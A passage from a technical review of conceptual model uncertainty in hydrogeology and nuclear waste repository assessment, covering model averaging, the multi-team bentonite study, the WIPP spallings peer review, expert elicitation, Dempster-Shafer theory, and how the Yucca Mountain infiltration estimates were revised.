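The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model, Parameter, and Scenario Uncertainty* (2007) extends model averaging to uncertainty about future conditions. Analysts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and two other institutions applied the method to uranium in groundwater at the Hanford Site's 300 Area, beside the Columbia River. They built eight models that differed in how they represented variation in the subsurface, changes in the river's level, and how uranium sticks to sediment. They calibrated the models against seven years of measured heads and uranium concentrations, then predicted concentrations for the next 20 years.

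The river might behave differently in future, so they ran every model under two scenarios for it. If the scenarios have probabilities π₁ and π₂, the combined prediction is

p(y) = Σ π_s × [Σ w_k p(y | M_k, scenario s)]

The analysts use the measurements to update the model weights w_k but leave the scenario weights at their initial values, because past data can't show directly which future will happen. This separates model uncertainty from scenario uncertainty, much as the WIPP assessment separates chance from lack of knowledge.

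The study showed that analysts can apply the whole procedure to a large, detailed model of a real site, which answers a practical objection to model averaging. It is a weaker test of long-term predictions, because the Hanford models predicted 20 years, while the NRC's main criterion for releasing a decommissioned site covers up to 1,000 years.

### Why different models fit the same data

At Yucca Flat, most of the difference in fit among the 25 models came from a handful of head measurements. For any one geology, changing the recharge method barely changed the errors at 52 of the 59 measurements. The information criteria therefore eliminated 23 models largely because of data from a few wells, and a problem with one of those wells might have changed the ranking.

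Hydrologists call this equifinality: different models reach the same result. A simple aquifer shows how it can happen. The flow of water through each square metre is

q = K × i

where K is the hydraulic conductivity and i is the slope of the water level. Suppose one model has a recharge of 10 units and a K of 1, and another has a recharge of 20 and a K of 2. The slope is the same in both, so every well shows the same level, and no number of head measurements could tell the models apart. But the second model carries twice as much water, and anything dissolved in it arrives in half the time.

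Calibration makes such matches more likely because it adjusts K until the levels agree, whatever recharge the modeller started with. Some of the calibrated inputs at Yucca Flat differed significantly between models.

Rojas, Feyen and Dassargues found the same problem in a hypothetical three-dimensional aquifer (*Conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater modeling*, 2008). Their models predicted considerably different amounts of water entering and leaving the system, but 16 head measurements couldn't distinguish between them.

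In 2010, Rojas, Feyen and two other colleagues used another hypothetical aquifer to find out which measurements would help. They started with seven models of varying complexity. Head measurements eliminated the two simplest but did little to separate the other five. Conductivity measurements helped more, and adding groundwater flow and river discharge measurements separated the models better still and drastically reduced the variance of the predictions. The simple aquifer suggests the same, since a flow measurement immediately distinguishes a recharge of 10 from a recharge of 20.

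Conductivity data also had a drawback. For some flows that the analysts hadn't used as data, a single surviving model gave predictions far from all the others, which offset part of the gain in accuracy. Rojas and Feyen suggest choosing the next measurement to look for data that could eliminate such a model.

The location of a measurement can matter as much as the quantity measured. The Yucca Flat models agreed closely in a trough where the heads are low, so more wells there would not help analysts choose between them. Ye and colleagues recommend collecting data upgradient of the trough, where the models disagree. A sampling plan that covered the area evenly would spend much of its budget on wells where all the models predict the heads equally well.

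### Eleven teams and one experiment

In the studies described so far, one group of analysts built all the models. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company instead gave the same problem to 11 teams from eight countries, and *Conceptual Uncertainties in Modelling the Interaction between Engineered and Natural Barriers*, by Finsterle, Lanyon and colleagues, describes the results.

The problem concerned bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. Many repository designs surround each waste canister with it, and how well it protects the canister depends partly on whether enough water reaches it from the rock. At the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory in Sweden, about 400 metres underground, experimenters drilled two holes 30 centimetres wide, filled them with three-metre-high stacks of bentonite blocks, and removed the blocks after 17 months. They also wetted a single block, 10 centimetres high,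 under controlled conditions in a laboratory.

Each team developed its own model from the same description of the site, which included maps of the fractures and statistics on the smaller ones. Some generated random networks of fractures and ignored the rock between them. Others turned such a network into a grid of blocks with varying properties. Hybrid models represented each fracture that crosses the hole and treated the rock further away as uniform.

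Every team reproduced the wetting time of the laboratory block well. For the full-size holes, the predicted time for the bentonite to become almost fully wet ranged from less than one year to more than 100 years. Each team's own range was much narrower, so a reader with only one team's report could not have known that the predictions of ten other competent teams, using the same data, differed by more than a factor of 100.

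The agreement in the laboratory gave the teams confidence in their models of the clay, and that confidence was probably justified. But in the laboratory test, water reached the whole outer surface of the block through a filter. In the field it came through a few fractures, and the wetting time depended on where those fractures met the hole and how much water they carried. The laboratory test therefore didn't cover the part of the problem on which the models differed.

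Calibration also influenced what the teams concluded about the rock. In a model that allows no flow through the rock between fractures, the fractures must carry more water to match the measured inflow. The model's users may then conclude that flow through the rock is unimportant, although they assumed this at the start. Finsterle and colleagues report that software had a similar influence. Teams with a program that could generate fracture networks tended to build their models around them.

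Some of the hundredfold spread must come from choices other than the conceptual model. Unlike Gallegos, the organisers didn't fix the input ranges or the codes, and the teams calibrated their models in different ways, mostly by eye or by comparing individual errors. Finsterle and colleagues attribute the spread to conceptual uncertainty, and the main reason to agree is that it was much smaller in the laboratory test, where the same teams used the same kinds of software.

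A later exercise applied the idea to whole repositories. *Comparing modelling approaches for a generic nuclear waste repository in salt* describes a four-year collaboration in which five international teams modelled a simplified repository in a salt dome. It was part of DECOVALEX-2023, a project that compares computer models of waste disposal. The aim was to build confidence in the methods of performance assessment or to identify where they need more research. Such an exercise can reveal how far the teams' results differ, but not whose are most accurate, because a generic repository has no real site where the results could be checked against measurements.

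### When parameters mattered more

In the 2008 study by Rojas and colleagues, disagreement between the models contributed at most 30% of the total uncertainty in the predictions, and the rest came from within the models. This is the opposite of the result at Yucca Flat.

One difference between the studies is how much the data had already constrained the inputs. The Yucca Flat models started from a regional model fitted to thousands of measurements, and the analysts varied only the conductivity. Rojas and colleagues sampled their models' inputs and parameters together and used 16 head measurements to constrain them.

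The share also depends on how wide the analysts make the input ranges. Suppose the within-model and between-model variances are both 1, so differences between the models account for 50% of the total. If the analysts double the spread of the predictions within each model without changing each model's mean, the within-model variance rises to 4 and the models' share falls to 20%, even though the models disagree as much as before. A percentage like 30% or 88% therefore describes a particular set of models with particular input ranges, and it would be a mistake to apply it to another site.

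The bentonite teams used several different sets of equations for the movement of water through clay. Some included trapped air, for example, and others ignored it. Finsterle and colleagues consider the differences between these equations minor compared with the uncertainty in their inputs. The teams' treatment of the fractures had much larger effects. Comparing total model uncertainty with total parameter uncertainty would hide this difference between the two modelling choices.

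The follow-up work on Yucca Flat is harder to classify. In *Incorporation of conceptual and parametric uncertainty into radionuclide flux estimates*, Reeves, Pohlmann and colleagues (2010) fed the results of the 25 regional models into a detailed model of the granite and calculated how much radioactivity would escape. They generated 200 random fracture networks for each regional model, or 5,000 in all. The amount that escaped depended mostly on the density of fractures and less on the flow patterns around the granite, which came from the regional models.

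Fracture density is an input parameter, but much of its apparent effect on the release may come from the choice among the 25 regional models. Reeves and colleagues couldn't measure the density of fractures that carry water. Tunnel maps showed between 2 and 5.5 fractures per metre, and evidence from other sites suggests that only about a tenth of fractures, or fewer, contribute to the flow. They therefore calibrated the density so that the flow through the granite matched the flow in each regional model. A regional model with more flow generally led to a higher density, and so to a larger release.

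Weighting the models also lowered both the expected release of radioactivity and its variance, compared with treating all the models equally. The choice between GLUE and the other methods can therefore affect the estimated release.

*Impact of Parameter Uncertainty, Variability, and Conceptual Model Errors*, a study of a pulse of water moving through unsaturated fractured rock, says that the relative size of these errors varies considerably with the physical processes, the available data and the purpose of the study. The evidence here seems to support that. Conceptual model uncertainty was the larger part of the total uncertainty at Yucca Flat and the smaller part in the hypothetical aquifer of Rojas and colleagues, and the analysts could not have known this in either case without running the alternative models.

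### Alternatives that nobody tried

This kind of comparison measures how sensitive the answer is to the choice among the alternatives in the set. The 25 weights at Yucca Flat add up to 100%, so they give no weight to a model that nobody proposed.

The models in a set also tend to share assumptions. All six of Gallegos's models were one-dimensional, so none could represent water running sideways along a layer and reaching the water table somewhere else. The 25 Yucca Flat models all sat inside the same regional model and would all inherit any error in it, so changing the geology and the recharge could not reveal such an error.

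Using independent teams reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Finsterle and colleagues warn that the 11 bentonite models used the same incomplete data and very similar equations, so their results varied less than those of truly independent models would. They also describe the number of possible conceptual models as "essentially infinite". More work didn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty, because the teams sometimes discovered new features of the site or had to change their minds about which ones mattered.

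Batelaan, Enemark and colleagues (2022), in *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research*, recommend that modellers aim for a set of hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, then try to refute them one by one. They admit that nobody can fully achieve this. It is still a useful target, because trying to cover every possibility forces modellers to look for what the existing models have in common.

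None of the bentonite teams' 11 predictions, which range from less than one year to more than 100, includes thermal or chemical effects. The experiment had no heater, and the organisers told the teams to leave these effects out to keep the problem manageable. Spent fuel gives off heat for a long time, however, and Finsterle and colleagues expect these effects to influence the clay in a real repository.

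## Expert judgement: peer review panels and probabilities for models

The bentonite teams could show how far their predictions differed, but not which prediction deserved the most trust. That requires judging the models themselves, and repository programmes have asked experts to do this in two ways. At WIPP, a panel judged each model adequate or inadequate. In other studies, experts have assigned a probability to each rival model, as two panels did for the 25 models of Yucca Flat.

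### Twenty-four verdicts

eCFR's *§ 194.27 Peer review* gives the EPA's rule for WIPP. An application has to document peer review of the conceptual models that DOE selected and developed, of its analysis of the waste, and of its evaluation of engineered barriers. The EPA wants an independent group of experts to do this work, following the NRC's guidelines for peer review of waste repositories.

DOE's six-member panel worked at Sandia from April to June 1996. The assessment used 24 conceptual models, on subjects ranging from climate change to the closing of the salt. Wilson, Porter and colleagues (1997) give the history of the panel's verdicts in *Conceptual Models Third Supplementary Peer Review Report*. In July 1996 the panel found 13 models adequate and 11 inadequate. DOE then supplied more information and changed some of the models. By December, when DOE had already sent its application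 to the EPA, only two models were still inadequate, one for spallings and one for chemical conditions in the repository.

Reviewers judge a model adequate if they consider it a reasonable approximation of the real disposal system. They also examine its assumptions, the alternatives DOE considered, and what would happen if the model were wrong. But the performance assessment does not use those findings. It in effect gives every model that passes a weight of 1, whether the model barely passed or nobody doubts it.

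If a panel were 95% sure that each of the 24 models was sound, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 24 were sound would be 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. The chance that the assessment reaches the right conclusion could be higher, because many of those errors might not affect the release. Still, 24 favourable verdicts would be weaker evidence about the whole assessment than they appear to be.

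### Gas, mud and degraded waste

Spallings are the solid waste that gas pressure forces up a borehole. Corroding metal and microbes produce gas in the closed repository, while the waste decays into weak, porous material. The gas pressure could approach 14.8 megapascals, the pressure from the weight of the rock above. If someone then drills into the waste, and the gas pressure exceeds that of the drilling mud at the bottom of the hole, gas rushes towards the hole. The gas may break waste loose and blow it to the surface with the mud.

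The model in DOE's application assumed steady erosion, in which escaping gas gradually wears the waste away. The panel objected that the main process might instead be tensile failure, in which gas inside the waste pulls it apart. This can happen just after the drill breaks through, when the pressure drops very steeply over a short distance near the hole.

The panel thought that DOE's experiments reproduced the model's assumptions. An experiment designed to produce erosion can measure how fast gas erodes the waste, but it can't show that erosion would happen in the repository. The laboratory test of the bentonite block had a similar weakness.

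In January 1997 DOE submitted more evidence, including measurements of waste strength, comparisons with similar processes elsewhere, and calculations of tensile failure. The panel found that some of this didn't match conditions at WIPP closely enough and that the rest was incomplete or poorly supported. It couldn't conclude that the model was conservative, or even that the model's results were conservative.

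### What changed by April 1997

Three months later the same panel found the release volumes in the application reasonable, and thought they might even be too high, but it still considered the model inadequate. The two findings are compatible because DOE had changed its question to whether the predicted volumes were reasonable, after considering other processes that could produce spallings. It didn't ask the panel to reconsider the old model or review a new one.

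DOE also had much better evidence by then. Its staff had made imitation waste from ingredients such as rusted iron, crushed glass, soil, salt, shredded paper and plastic, wetted it with brine, compressed it, and measured how much tension it could take before it broke. Dried samples were about twice as strong as wet ones of similar composition. DOE argued that waste at high gas pressure would probably be dry, because the reactions that produce the gas use up the brine.

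They used these strengths in a new calculation of how the cavity around the borehole grew from the moment the drill broke through. The largest volume it gave was 0.25 cubic metres, whereas the application had used 0.5 to 4.0. Two other methods served as checks on it.

The third piece of evidence came from the gas industry. Operators of coalbed gas wells deliberately release the pressure in a well so that the coal around it breaks up and leaves a cavity. The cavity eventually stops growing, even if they keep releasing the pressure. The pressure gradient at WIPP would probably be less steep, and there would be only one release of pressure. The panel called cavity formation in coalbed wells a "highly plausible analog" for spallings, though it noted that the comparison didn't cover every part of the process.

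The panel also considered what would happen if some of DOE's assumptions were wrong:

| Estimate | Volume of spalled waste (cubic metres) |
|---|---|
| Range used in the application | 0.5 to 4.0 |
| New cavity calculation, largest result | 0.25 |
| With waste half as strong as DOE's lower value for dry waste | about 0.9 |
| With steeper stresses from very rapid gas flow | about 0.7 |

The panel accepted the volumes because both of its higher figures are lower than most of the application's range. However, it looked at the two changes separately. Weaker waste multiplies the volume by 3.6 and rapid flow multiplies it by 2.8. If both applied and the effects multiplied, the volume would be about 2.5 cubic metres, slightly above the middle of the application's range, so the margin depends on the two problems not occurring together. The panel did not make this combined estimate, and DOE had persuaded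 it that such weak waste was an unreasonable assumption.

The other disputed model covered the magnesium oxide that DOE planned to pack around the waste. It would absorb carbon dioxide, which would help keep the radioactive elements from dissolving. The panel worried that a crust would form on the pellets and stop the reaction. New experiments showed that the crust was porous and that much of the new mineral could form in the brine, away from the pellets. The panel then accepted the model unchanged. An "inadequate" verdict could therefore mean just that DOE hadn't yet shown the model to be adequate.

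### The replacement model

The EPA agreed with the panel that the spallings model was inadequate but that its results were acceptable, and certified WIPP in 1998. Sandia then built a new model for the first recertification. A new panel of three, Yew, Hanson and Teufel (2003), reviewed it in *Spallings Conceptual Model Peer Review Report*.

The new model treats tensile failure as the process that breaks the waste. It calculates how gas flows through the waste towards the hole, then uses that flow to calculate the stresses in the waste. The waste fails where the tension exceeds its strength, but it moves only if the gas is fast enough to lift the particles. The model also calculates how the gas pushes the column of mud up the hole. The model's results agreed reasonably well with a field test in a coalbed gas well, which added some evidence from outside the laboratory.

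Yew and colleagues found the model adequate, with no dissent. But two of its assumptions served mainly to make the numerical solution work. One is a thin zone of damaged rock just ahead of the drill bit, which prevents a sudden jump in pressure that would make the calculation unstable. The other is a length, normally 20 centimetres, over which the model averages the stress to test whether the waste has failed. The calculated stress is zero at the surface of the cavity, so without the averaging the model would never predict spallings. If the length is too great, compression deeper in the waste cancels out the tension, and the model again predicts no spallings.

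The panel called the averaging length "an artifice required to get non-zero spallings volume". Sandia ran a few cases with half, double and four times the normal length, and the panel concluded that the effect on the volume may be small. These results are somewhat reassuring, but no laboratory measurement supported the choice of length.

One of the panel's criteria was whether Sandia had considered plausible alternative models. Sandia presented none, and the panel commented that the original model could count as "an unacceptable alternative". The panel judged that the largest uncertainty would come from the inputs, especially the properties of waste after thousands of years of decay. This may be right, but the panel saw only one model, so its ranking was a judgement based on experience.

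The panel thought the input ranges for the waste properties were reasonable but declined to call them conservative, because that would require knowing what condition the waste ends up in.

### Accepting results from a rejected model

The EPA had good reasons to accept the volumes in 1998. The rest of the assessment took only a volume from the spallings model and multiplied it by the concentration of radioactivity in the waste, so a mistake about erosion could affect the release only by making the volume wrong. By then there was separate evidence about the volume. The new calculations would have to be too low by a factor of 16 before the true volume exceeded the top of the application's range. The same reviewers had also turned DOE down in January, so they were not lenient. Finally, the part of § 194.27 on conceptual models requires DOE to document the review but does not require every verdict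 to be favourable.

The first objection concerns the calculations that supported keeping the old volumes. The panel never reviewed these calculations as a conceptual model, and it didn't examine all the validation material in detail. The literature apparently contained no experimental test of the flow equations under such rapid changes. The panel said that DOE should do more validation if it ever proposed these methods as part of a new model. DOE therefore defended an inadequate model with calculations that hadn't gone through the review a replacement would have needed.

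Letting a developer answer criticism of a model by saying that its result is about right would also set a bad precedent. Peer review of models can then turn into peer review of results, and nobody can check results for the next 10,000 years. A wrong model may give a reasonable volume for the present design and a bad one after a change in the waste or the backfill, and reviewers could not tell this from the model itself.

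On balance, the decision seems justified for certification, mainly because the new evidence put the volumes well below most of the range in use and the rules required another assessment within a few years. Using the old model to describe uncertainty would be harder to justify. In 1996, the erosion model determined how spallings varied from one set of inputs to the next, and evidence that the volumes were too high does not show that they varied for the right reasons.

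### Two ways to put a number on a model

*2 Methods for the Structured Assessment of Model Uncertainty by Experts* (Zio and Apostolakis, 1996) describes two ways for experts to assess models without simply accepting or rejecting them. In the alternate-hypotheses method, the experts list plausible models and judge how likely each is to be valid. In the adjustment-factor method, they choose one reference model and judge how far its predictions might be off.

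Spallings can illustrate both. For the first method, suppose the erosion model gives 2 cubic metres and the tensile failure model gives 0.25, and the experts assign them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. (The weights and the 2 are invented.) The mean is

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.78 cubic metres

and disagreement between the models gives a standard deviation of 0.8. Neither model predicts a volume anywhere near the mean. If the truth is a bit of both, with some erosion and some tensile failure, the list doesn't include it.

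For the second method, take tensile failure as the reference model and write

true volume = E × 0.25

where E is the adjustment factor. Suppose the experts think E is as likely to be above 1 as below it and has a 5% chance of exceeding 4. If the logarithm of E follows a normal distribution, then:

- the median volume is 0.25 cubic metres
- the mean is about 0.36
- there is a 5% chance that the volume exceeds 1
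- there is about a 21% chance that it exceeds 0.5, the bottom of the range in DOE's application

This method needs only one working model, and it partly addresses the problem of missing models because E can cover errors from processes that nobody has thought to model. But the experts have to know how wrong such a model tends to be, and they have little evidence about processes that nobody has observed. The method also combines the reasons for doubt into a single number. If one expert chose a wide E because of erosion and another because of weak waste, they would give the same distribution, and a reader couldn't tell which experiment would narrow it.

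A multiplying factor also fails completely when the reference model predicts zero. No value of E can change the zero that the Culebra model gave for groundwater releases at WIPP, for example. The experts would have to add an amount instead, as in

true release = predicted release + E

and to choose that amount they would need to imagine how the contamination might get out, which is most of the work of building an alternative model. A factor applied to the size of a dose can't move its timing either, so it would be a poor way to represent the disagreement about pores and cracks.

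Zio and Apostolakis treat both methods as tools for sensitivity analysis. The experts can vary the weights or the factor, see how much the result changes, and argue about the parts that matter. Their case study uses rival models of groundwater flow and transport in unsaturated, fractured tuff, the same kind of rock as in Gallegos's six models. They place the methods within a procedure that a committee on earthquake hazards proposed, in which a "technical facilitator/integrator" runs the experts' discussions and takes responsibility for combining their views.

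### Volcanoes near Yucca Mountain

The best-known elicitation for Yucca Mountain used a similar procedure. Small volcanoes have erupted in the region, the latest roughly 80,000 years ago, and DOE needed the probability that molten rock would rise through the repository. There have been too few eruptions to estimate this probability from statistics alone. It depends on where volcanoes are likely to form, and geologists had several models for predicting this. Some models used zones with a constant rate of volcanism in each, and others assumed that new volcanoes tend to form near old ones.

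DOE's contractor convened ten experts, who attended workshops and field trips, heard advocates of different models, and then gave their assessments in individual interviews. Each expert could use several models and weight them. The contractor combined their results in 1996, weighting the experts equally. The mean probability of molten rock reaching the repository was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, with a 90% range from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

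The rules for Yucca Mountain let DOE leave out any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, which is 10⁻⁸ a year. If the experts' mean had been just over a third lower, DOE could have argued for leaving out volcanic activity, one of the two main sources of the dose calculated in 2008.

The elicitation kept the minority models in the answer, with their weights, which the WIPP verdicts couldn't do. The spread showed that the experts' uncertainty covered a factor of about 100, and DOE could then sample the rate in the TSPA. This took several workshops and a long report for a single input, so no project could do it for every model choice.

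Mishra (2002), in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, describes a much simpler approach from Sweden. For many inputs, the Swedish assessors had only a reasonable value and a pessimistic one, to which they assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. They considered this as much detail as the available information could support. The method is quick, but using the same split for every input can't reflect how strong the evidence is for each.

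Equal weights for experts can also be disputed. HaDuong (2008) objects that averaging favours whichever view has the most supporters, while a scientific theory should be judged on its merits. If eight of the ten geologists had learned the same model from the same textbook, that model would get most of the weight, much as copies of model A reduce model B's share in an equally weighted list. One defence is that the elicitation aims to represent what informed scientists believe, so the number who hold each view is relevant. Some elicitations instead weight experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers later become known, which is hard to do for volcanoes that appear once in tens of thousands of years.

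### Belief that stays unassigned

Both the volcanic study and the alternate-hypotheses method require an expert's weights to add up to 1, even if the expert has no idea how to divide them. Baraldi, Compare and Zio (2014) describe the objection that using probability can force assumptions the available information doesn't justify. For example, not knowing which value in a range is more likely is different from knowing that all are equally likely.

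Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an expert leave some belief unassigned. The expert divides a total of 1 among sets of models, so a share can go to "A or B" without saying which. Two numbers then describe each model:

belief in B = all the shares that go to B alone

plausibility of B = all the shares that go to any set containing B

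Return to the earlier example, where model A predicts a dose of 1, model B predicts 10, and the limit is 5. Suppose an expert assigns 0.5 to A, 0.1 to B, and 0.4 to "A or B". The belief in B is 0.1 and its plausibility is 0.5. The answer depends on what happens to the unassigned 0.4:

| Unassigned belief | Weight of B | Mean dose | Chance of exceeding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0.1 | 1.9 | about 10% |
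| Split evenly | 0.3 | 3.7 | about 29% |
| All to B | 0.5 | 5.5 | about 48% |

An analyst who insisted on probabilities would probably split the 0.4 evenly and report a mean of 3.7, which passes. Dempster–Shafer theory gives a range of 1.9 to 5.5, which includes the limit. The range describes the expert's state of mind better, but a regulator would need another rule to decide whether to approve the site, such as requiring the upper end to pass.

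Baraldi and Zio (2010), in *A comparison between probabilistic and Dempster-Shafer Theory approaches to Model Uncertainty Analysis*, applied both approaches to a model of groundwater flow at a repository site. They assumed three experts were available to judge the rock's properties and how the water flows, and used the experts' opinions first as probabilities and then as belief and plausibility.

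Dempster-Shafer theory can give unreasonable results when it is used to combine the judgements of several experts. Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' shares of belief, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest. Suppose one geologist gives 0.99 to model A and 0.01 to model C, and another gives 0.99 to model B and 0.01 to model C. Model C is the only one that both allow, so the rule assigns it all the belief, although each geologist thought it almost certainly wrong. Lotfi Zadeh raised this objection decades ago.

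Leaving some belief unassigned mostly solves the problem. If each geologist moves 0.1 of belief from their favourite model to unassigned, the rule gives about 47% to each of A and B and about 1% to C, with 5% unassigned. So the paradox comes largely from overconfident experts, and overconfidence is common enough to matter. The rule also assumes that the experts have independent evidence, which is not the case when geologists have studied the same few boreholes.

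*Parameter and model uncertainty analysis using dempster-shafer theory*, a study of nuclear power plants, presents two other ways to handle rival models. Weighted mixing averages the models' results. Enveloping sets bounds wide enough to include every model, without using weights. In the two-model example, enveloping would put the chance of exceeding the limit anywhere from almost zero to 95%. A regulator who looked only at the upper end would come close to applying Gallegos and Brown's proposed rule that a site must pass under every credible model.

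Assigning a share to "A or B" still assumes that one of the two is right. HaDuong uses a variant called the transferable belief model, which also allows some belief to be assigned to the possibility that none of the listed models is right. This serves the same purpose as the reserved weight w₀.

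## Field evidence that overturned conceptual models

An expert who reserves some probability for the possibility that every listed model is wrong has to decide how much. One guide is how often new field data have overturned trusted models.

### How often it happens

Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defined a surprise as new data that makes the prevailing conceptual model invalid, and estimated that surprises occur in 20–30% of groundwater model analyses. Measurements that change an input but leave the rest of the model intact would not qualify.

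Hydrologists can look for surprises with a post-audit, which compares an old model's predictions with what happened. Bredehoeft cites several, including ones from Nebraska and California. Another concerns the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota, whose model predicted that 98–99% of the pumped water would leak in from the aquifer above. According to *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, leakage supplied only 33%, another 35–53% flowed in sideways, and the rest came from storage or the bedrock.

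The 20–30% figure is rough, and Bredehoeft calls the data behind it limited. The cases weren't a random sample, and one author decided which counted as surprises. Failed predictions make more interesting papers than successful ones, which would push the rate up, but surprises go undetected at sites where nobody collects more data, which would push it down. A small sample would leave a wide margin of error even if it were random. Seven surprises in 30 analyses, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 42%.

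The rate also doesn't show whether the old analysis gave any warning. *Post Audit of Groundwater Model Predictions under Changing Conditions* recommends estimating how uncertain the original predictions were, for instance with Monte Carlo runs, before revising the model. A similar check for the two American repositories is whether the earlier input ranges included the later values.

### More water at Yucca Mountain

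Flint, Flint and colleagues, in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, trace how the project's view of water in the mountain changed. In the first detailed model, from 1983, about 6 millimetres of water soaked in each year and ran down cracks in the rock that would hold the waste. In a model published in 1984, 4.5 millimetres soaked in each year, but a porous layer above the repository diverted 4 millimetres sideways, and the remaining 0.5 millimetres seeped down through the pores of the repository rock. The 1984 model guided the project for about a decade.

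The figure of 0.5 millimetres a year lasted partly because the flow model seemed to require it. Under gravity alone, the pores can carry no more water than the rock's hydraulic conductivity allows, and the 1991 assessment put the average conductivity at 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second, or about 0.6 millimetres a year. In the composite-porosity model, a flow well above that would fill the pores before much water entered the cracks, but measurements showed that the pores were only partly full. Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, report that in simulations for the 1984 assessment, 0.5 millimetres a year was the most that could pass and still match those measurements.

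In the 1990s, measurements in shallow boreholes led to much higher estimates of infiltration. Deep borehole temperatures and pockets of trapped groundwater both suggested 5 to 10 millimetres a year over most of the repository. When modellers put the new infiltration maps into the composite-porosity model, the simulated rock filled with water. Some of them compensated for this error in the model by scaling the maps down until it worked again.

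By 1995 most of the project's hydrologists had accepted that water flows through cracks at the depth of the repository. In the newer models, the cracks and the pores in the rock had separate water pressures. Some modellers also cut the contact area between the two by a factor of 100 or more, so that water could run past rock that stayed fairly dry. Estimated travel times to the water table fell from around 100,000 years to less than 10,000.

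Rechard and colleagues give the flows that each assessment used. For the present climate they were:

| Assessment | Water flow (millimetres a year) |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 1991 | exponential distribution with a mean of 1 |
| 1993 | exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 |
| 1995 | 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.5 to 2 |
| 1998 | 7.7, with alternatives three times lower and higher |
| 2000 | 4.1 in the middle case |
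| 2008 | 3.3 in the case with the most weight (62%) |

Some of these flows are at the repository and others are just below the surface, so small differences between them mean little. But the estimates up to 1995 clearly gave too little weight to 5 millimetres a year. The 1984 and 1995 ranges excluded it, the 1991 distribution gave it a probability of less than 1%, and the 1993 distribution gave it about 1 in 20,000.

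The early assessments used flows that large, up to 20 millimetres in the 1984 work, but only for wetter future climates, not for the mountain today.

The later values are also estimates. The EPA noted that no reliable direct measurement of this flow existed, and the estimates kept changing after 1998. DOE had the infiltration model rebuilt after finding messages that raised questions about whether quality assurance records had been fabricated. The new model gave a median of 14 millimetres, but rock temperatures best matched a much lower case, so the 3.3 millimetre case got most of the weight in 2008.

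### Would a wider range have been enough?

An analyst could have raised the flow to 5 millimetres a year in the old model and kept the pores from filling by also raising the rock's conductivity. The 1993 assessment already included conductivities of up to 20 millimetres a year, after a measurement from one more well. Wider parameter ranges could therefore have accounted for the amount of water without a new model, but if the chlorine-36 evidence is right, they could not have accounted for its speed.

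Nuclear tests in the atmosphere in the 1950s and early 1960s produced a large pulse of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine, which fell with the rain. In the 1990s, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory washed salts out of rock from a tunnel that DOE had dug into the mountain. *Chlorine-36 investigations of groundwater infiltration in the Exploratory Studies Facility* treated a ratio of chlorine-36 to total chlorine above 1,250 × 10⁻¹⁵ as a sign of water less than 40 years old. Eventually 37 of 288 samples exceeded that ratio, at depths of 200 to 300 metres.

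The travel-time formula from the first section shows why this matters. For water to move 200 metres through pores in 50 years, with θ at 0.1, the flow would have to be

q = Lθ / t = 200 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.4 metres a year

or 400 millimetres, which is more than twice the 170 millimetres of rain and snow that fall on the site. No believable range for q includes that, so at least some of the water must have taken a faster route. Flint and colleagues describe one that needs thin soil, at least 1 or 2 millimetres of infiltration a year, and a fault that lets water bypass the porous layer. They think only a small fraction of the water goes that way.

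### The attempt to reproduce the chlorine-36 results

DOE asked for an independent check because fast routes could affect the repository's performance. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) describes this work. The team drilled 50 new boreholes across two zones where Los Alamos had found high ratios. The first attempt, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, failed because pulverising the samples released old chlorine from inside the rock, which diluted any signal. The team then agreed on a gentler method, soaking the crushed rock for an hour.

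With that method, the Survey and Livermore measured ratios between 137 and 615 (in units of 10⁻¹⁵) in 34 samples from around one fault, with no sign of bomb-test chlorine. The two sides then tested core from a short side tunnel at the same fault. Livermore's six samples gave 226 to 717, while Los Alamos's seven gave 1,016 to 8,558.

The two laboratories' results agreed when both analysed samples that the Survey had prepared. The conflict therefore probably came from contamination, sample preparation, or real differences between pieces of rock, rather than from the final measurement. The study did not determine which of these was the cause, and recommended a new study with fresh samples.

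Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the bomb tests also released, provides some separate evidence for fast routes. Water from a few faulted areas contained enough tritium to count as modern even by the Survey's stricter threshold.

Before the tunnel results came in, most of the hydrologists had already accepted that water flows mainly through cracks, so that change doesn't depend on this dispute. If Los Alamos was wrong, the case for very fast routes is weaker, but the pores still can't easily carry 5 millimetres a year.

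The 1991 and 1993 assessments had both already run the weeps model of flow through cracks, and Flint and colleagues say the 1983 model may be closer to the view of 2000 than any model in between. The project had thought of roughly the right model early on but then gave it too little weight.

Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, note that changing a conceptual model often means rebuilding the whole numerical model, which is one reason a team may keep the model it has. They also point out that modellers can turn uncertainty about the conceptual model into uncertainty about parameters by adding processes to the model. The newer Yucca Mountain models did this by no longer assigning fractures and pores the same pressure, which let analysts vary how strongly the two interact.

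### The idea that water had risen from below

In every model so far, water moves down. In 1989 Jerry Szymanski, a DOE geologist, proposed that hot water had repeatedly risen through the mountain. *Questioning the conceptual model* (Harper, 2022) gives a sympathetic account of his proposal. Szymanski thought that stress in the crust slowly opens and closes fractures, which changes the level of the water table, and that heat from below can drive water up open faults. Veins of calcite and silica near the surface seemed to be deposits from this water.

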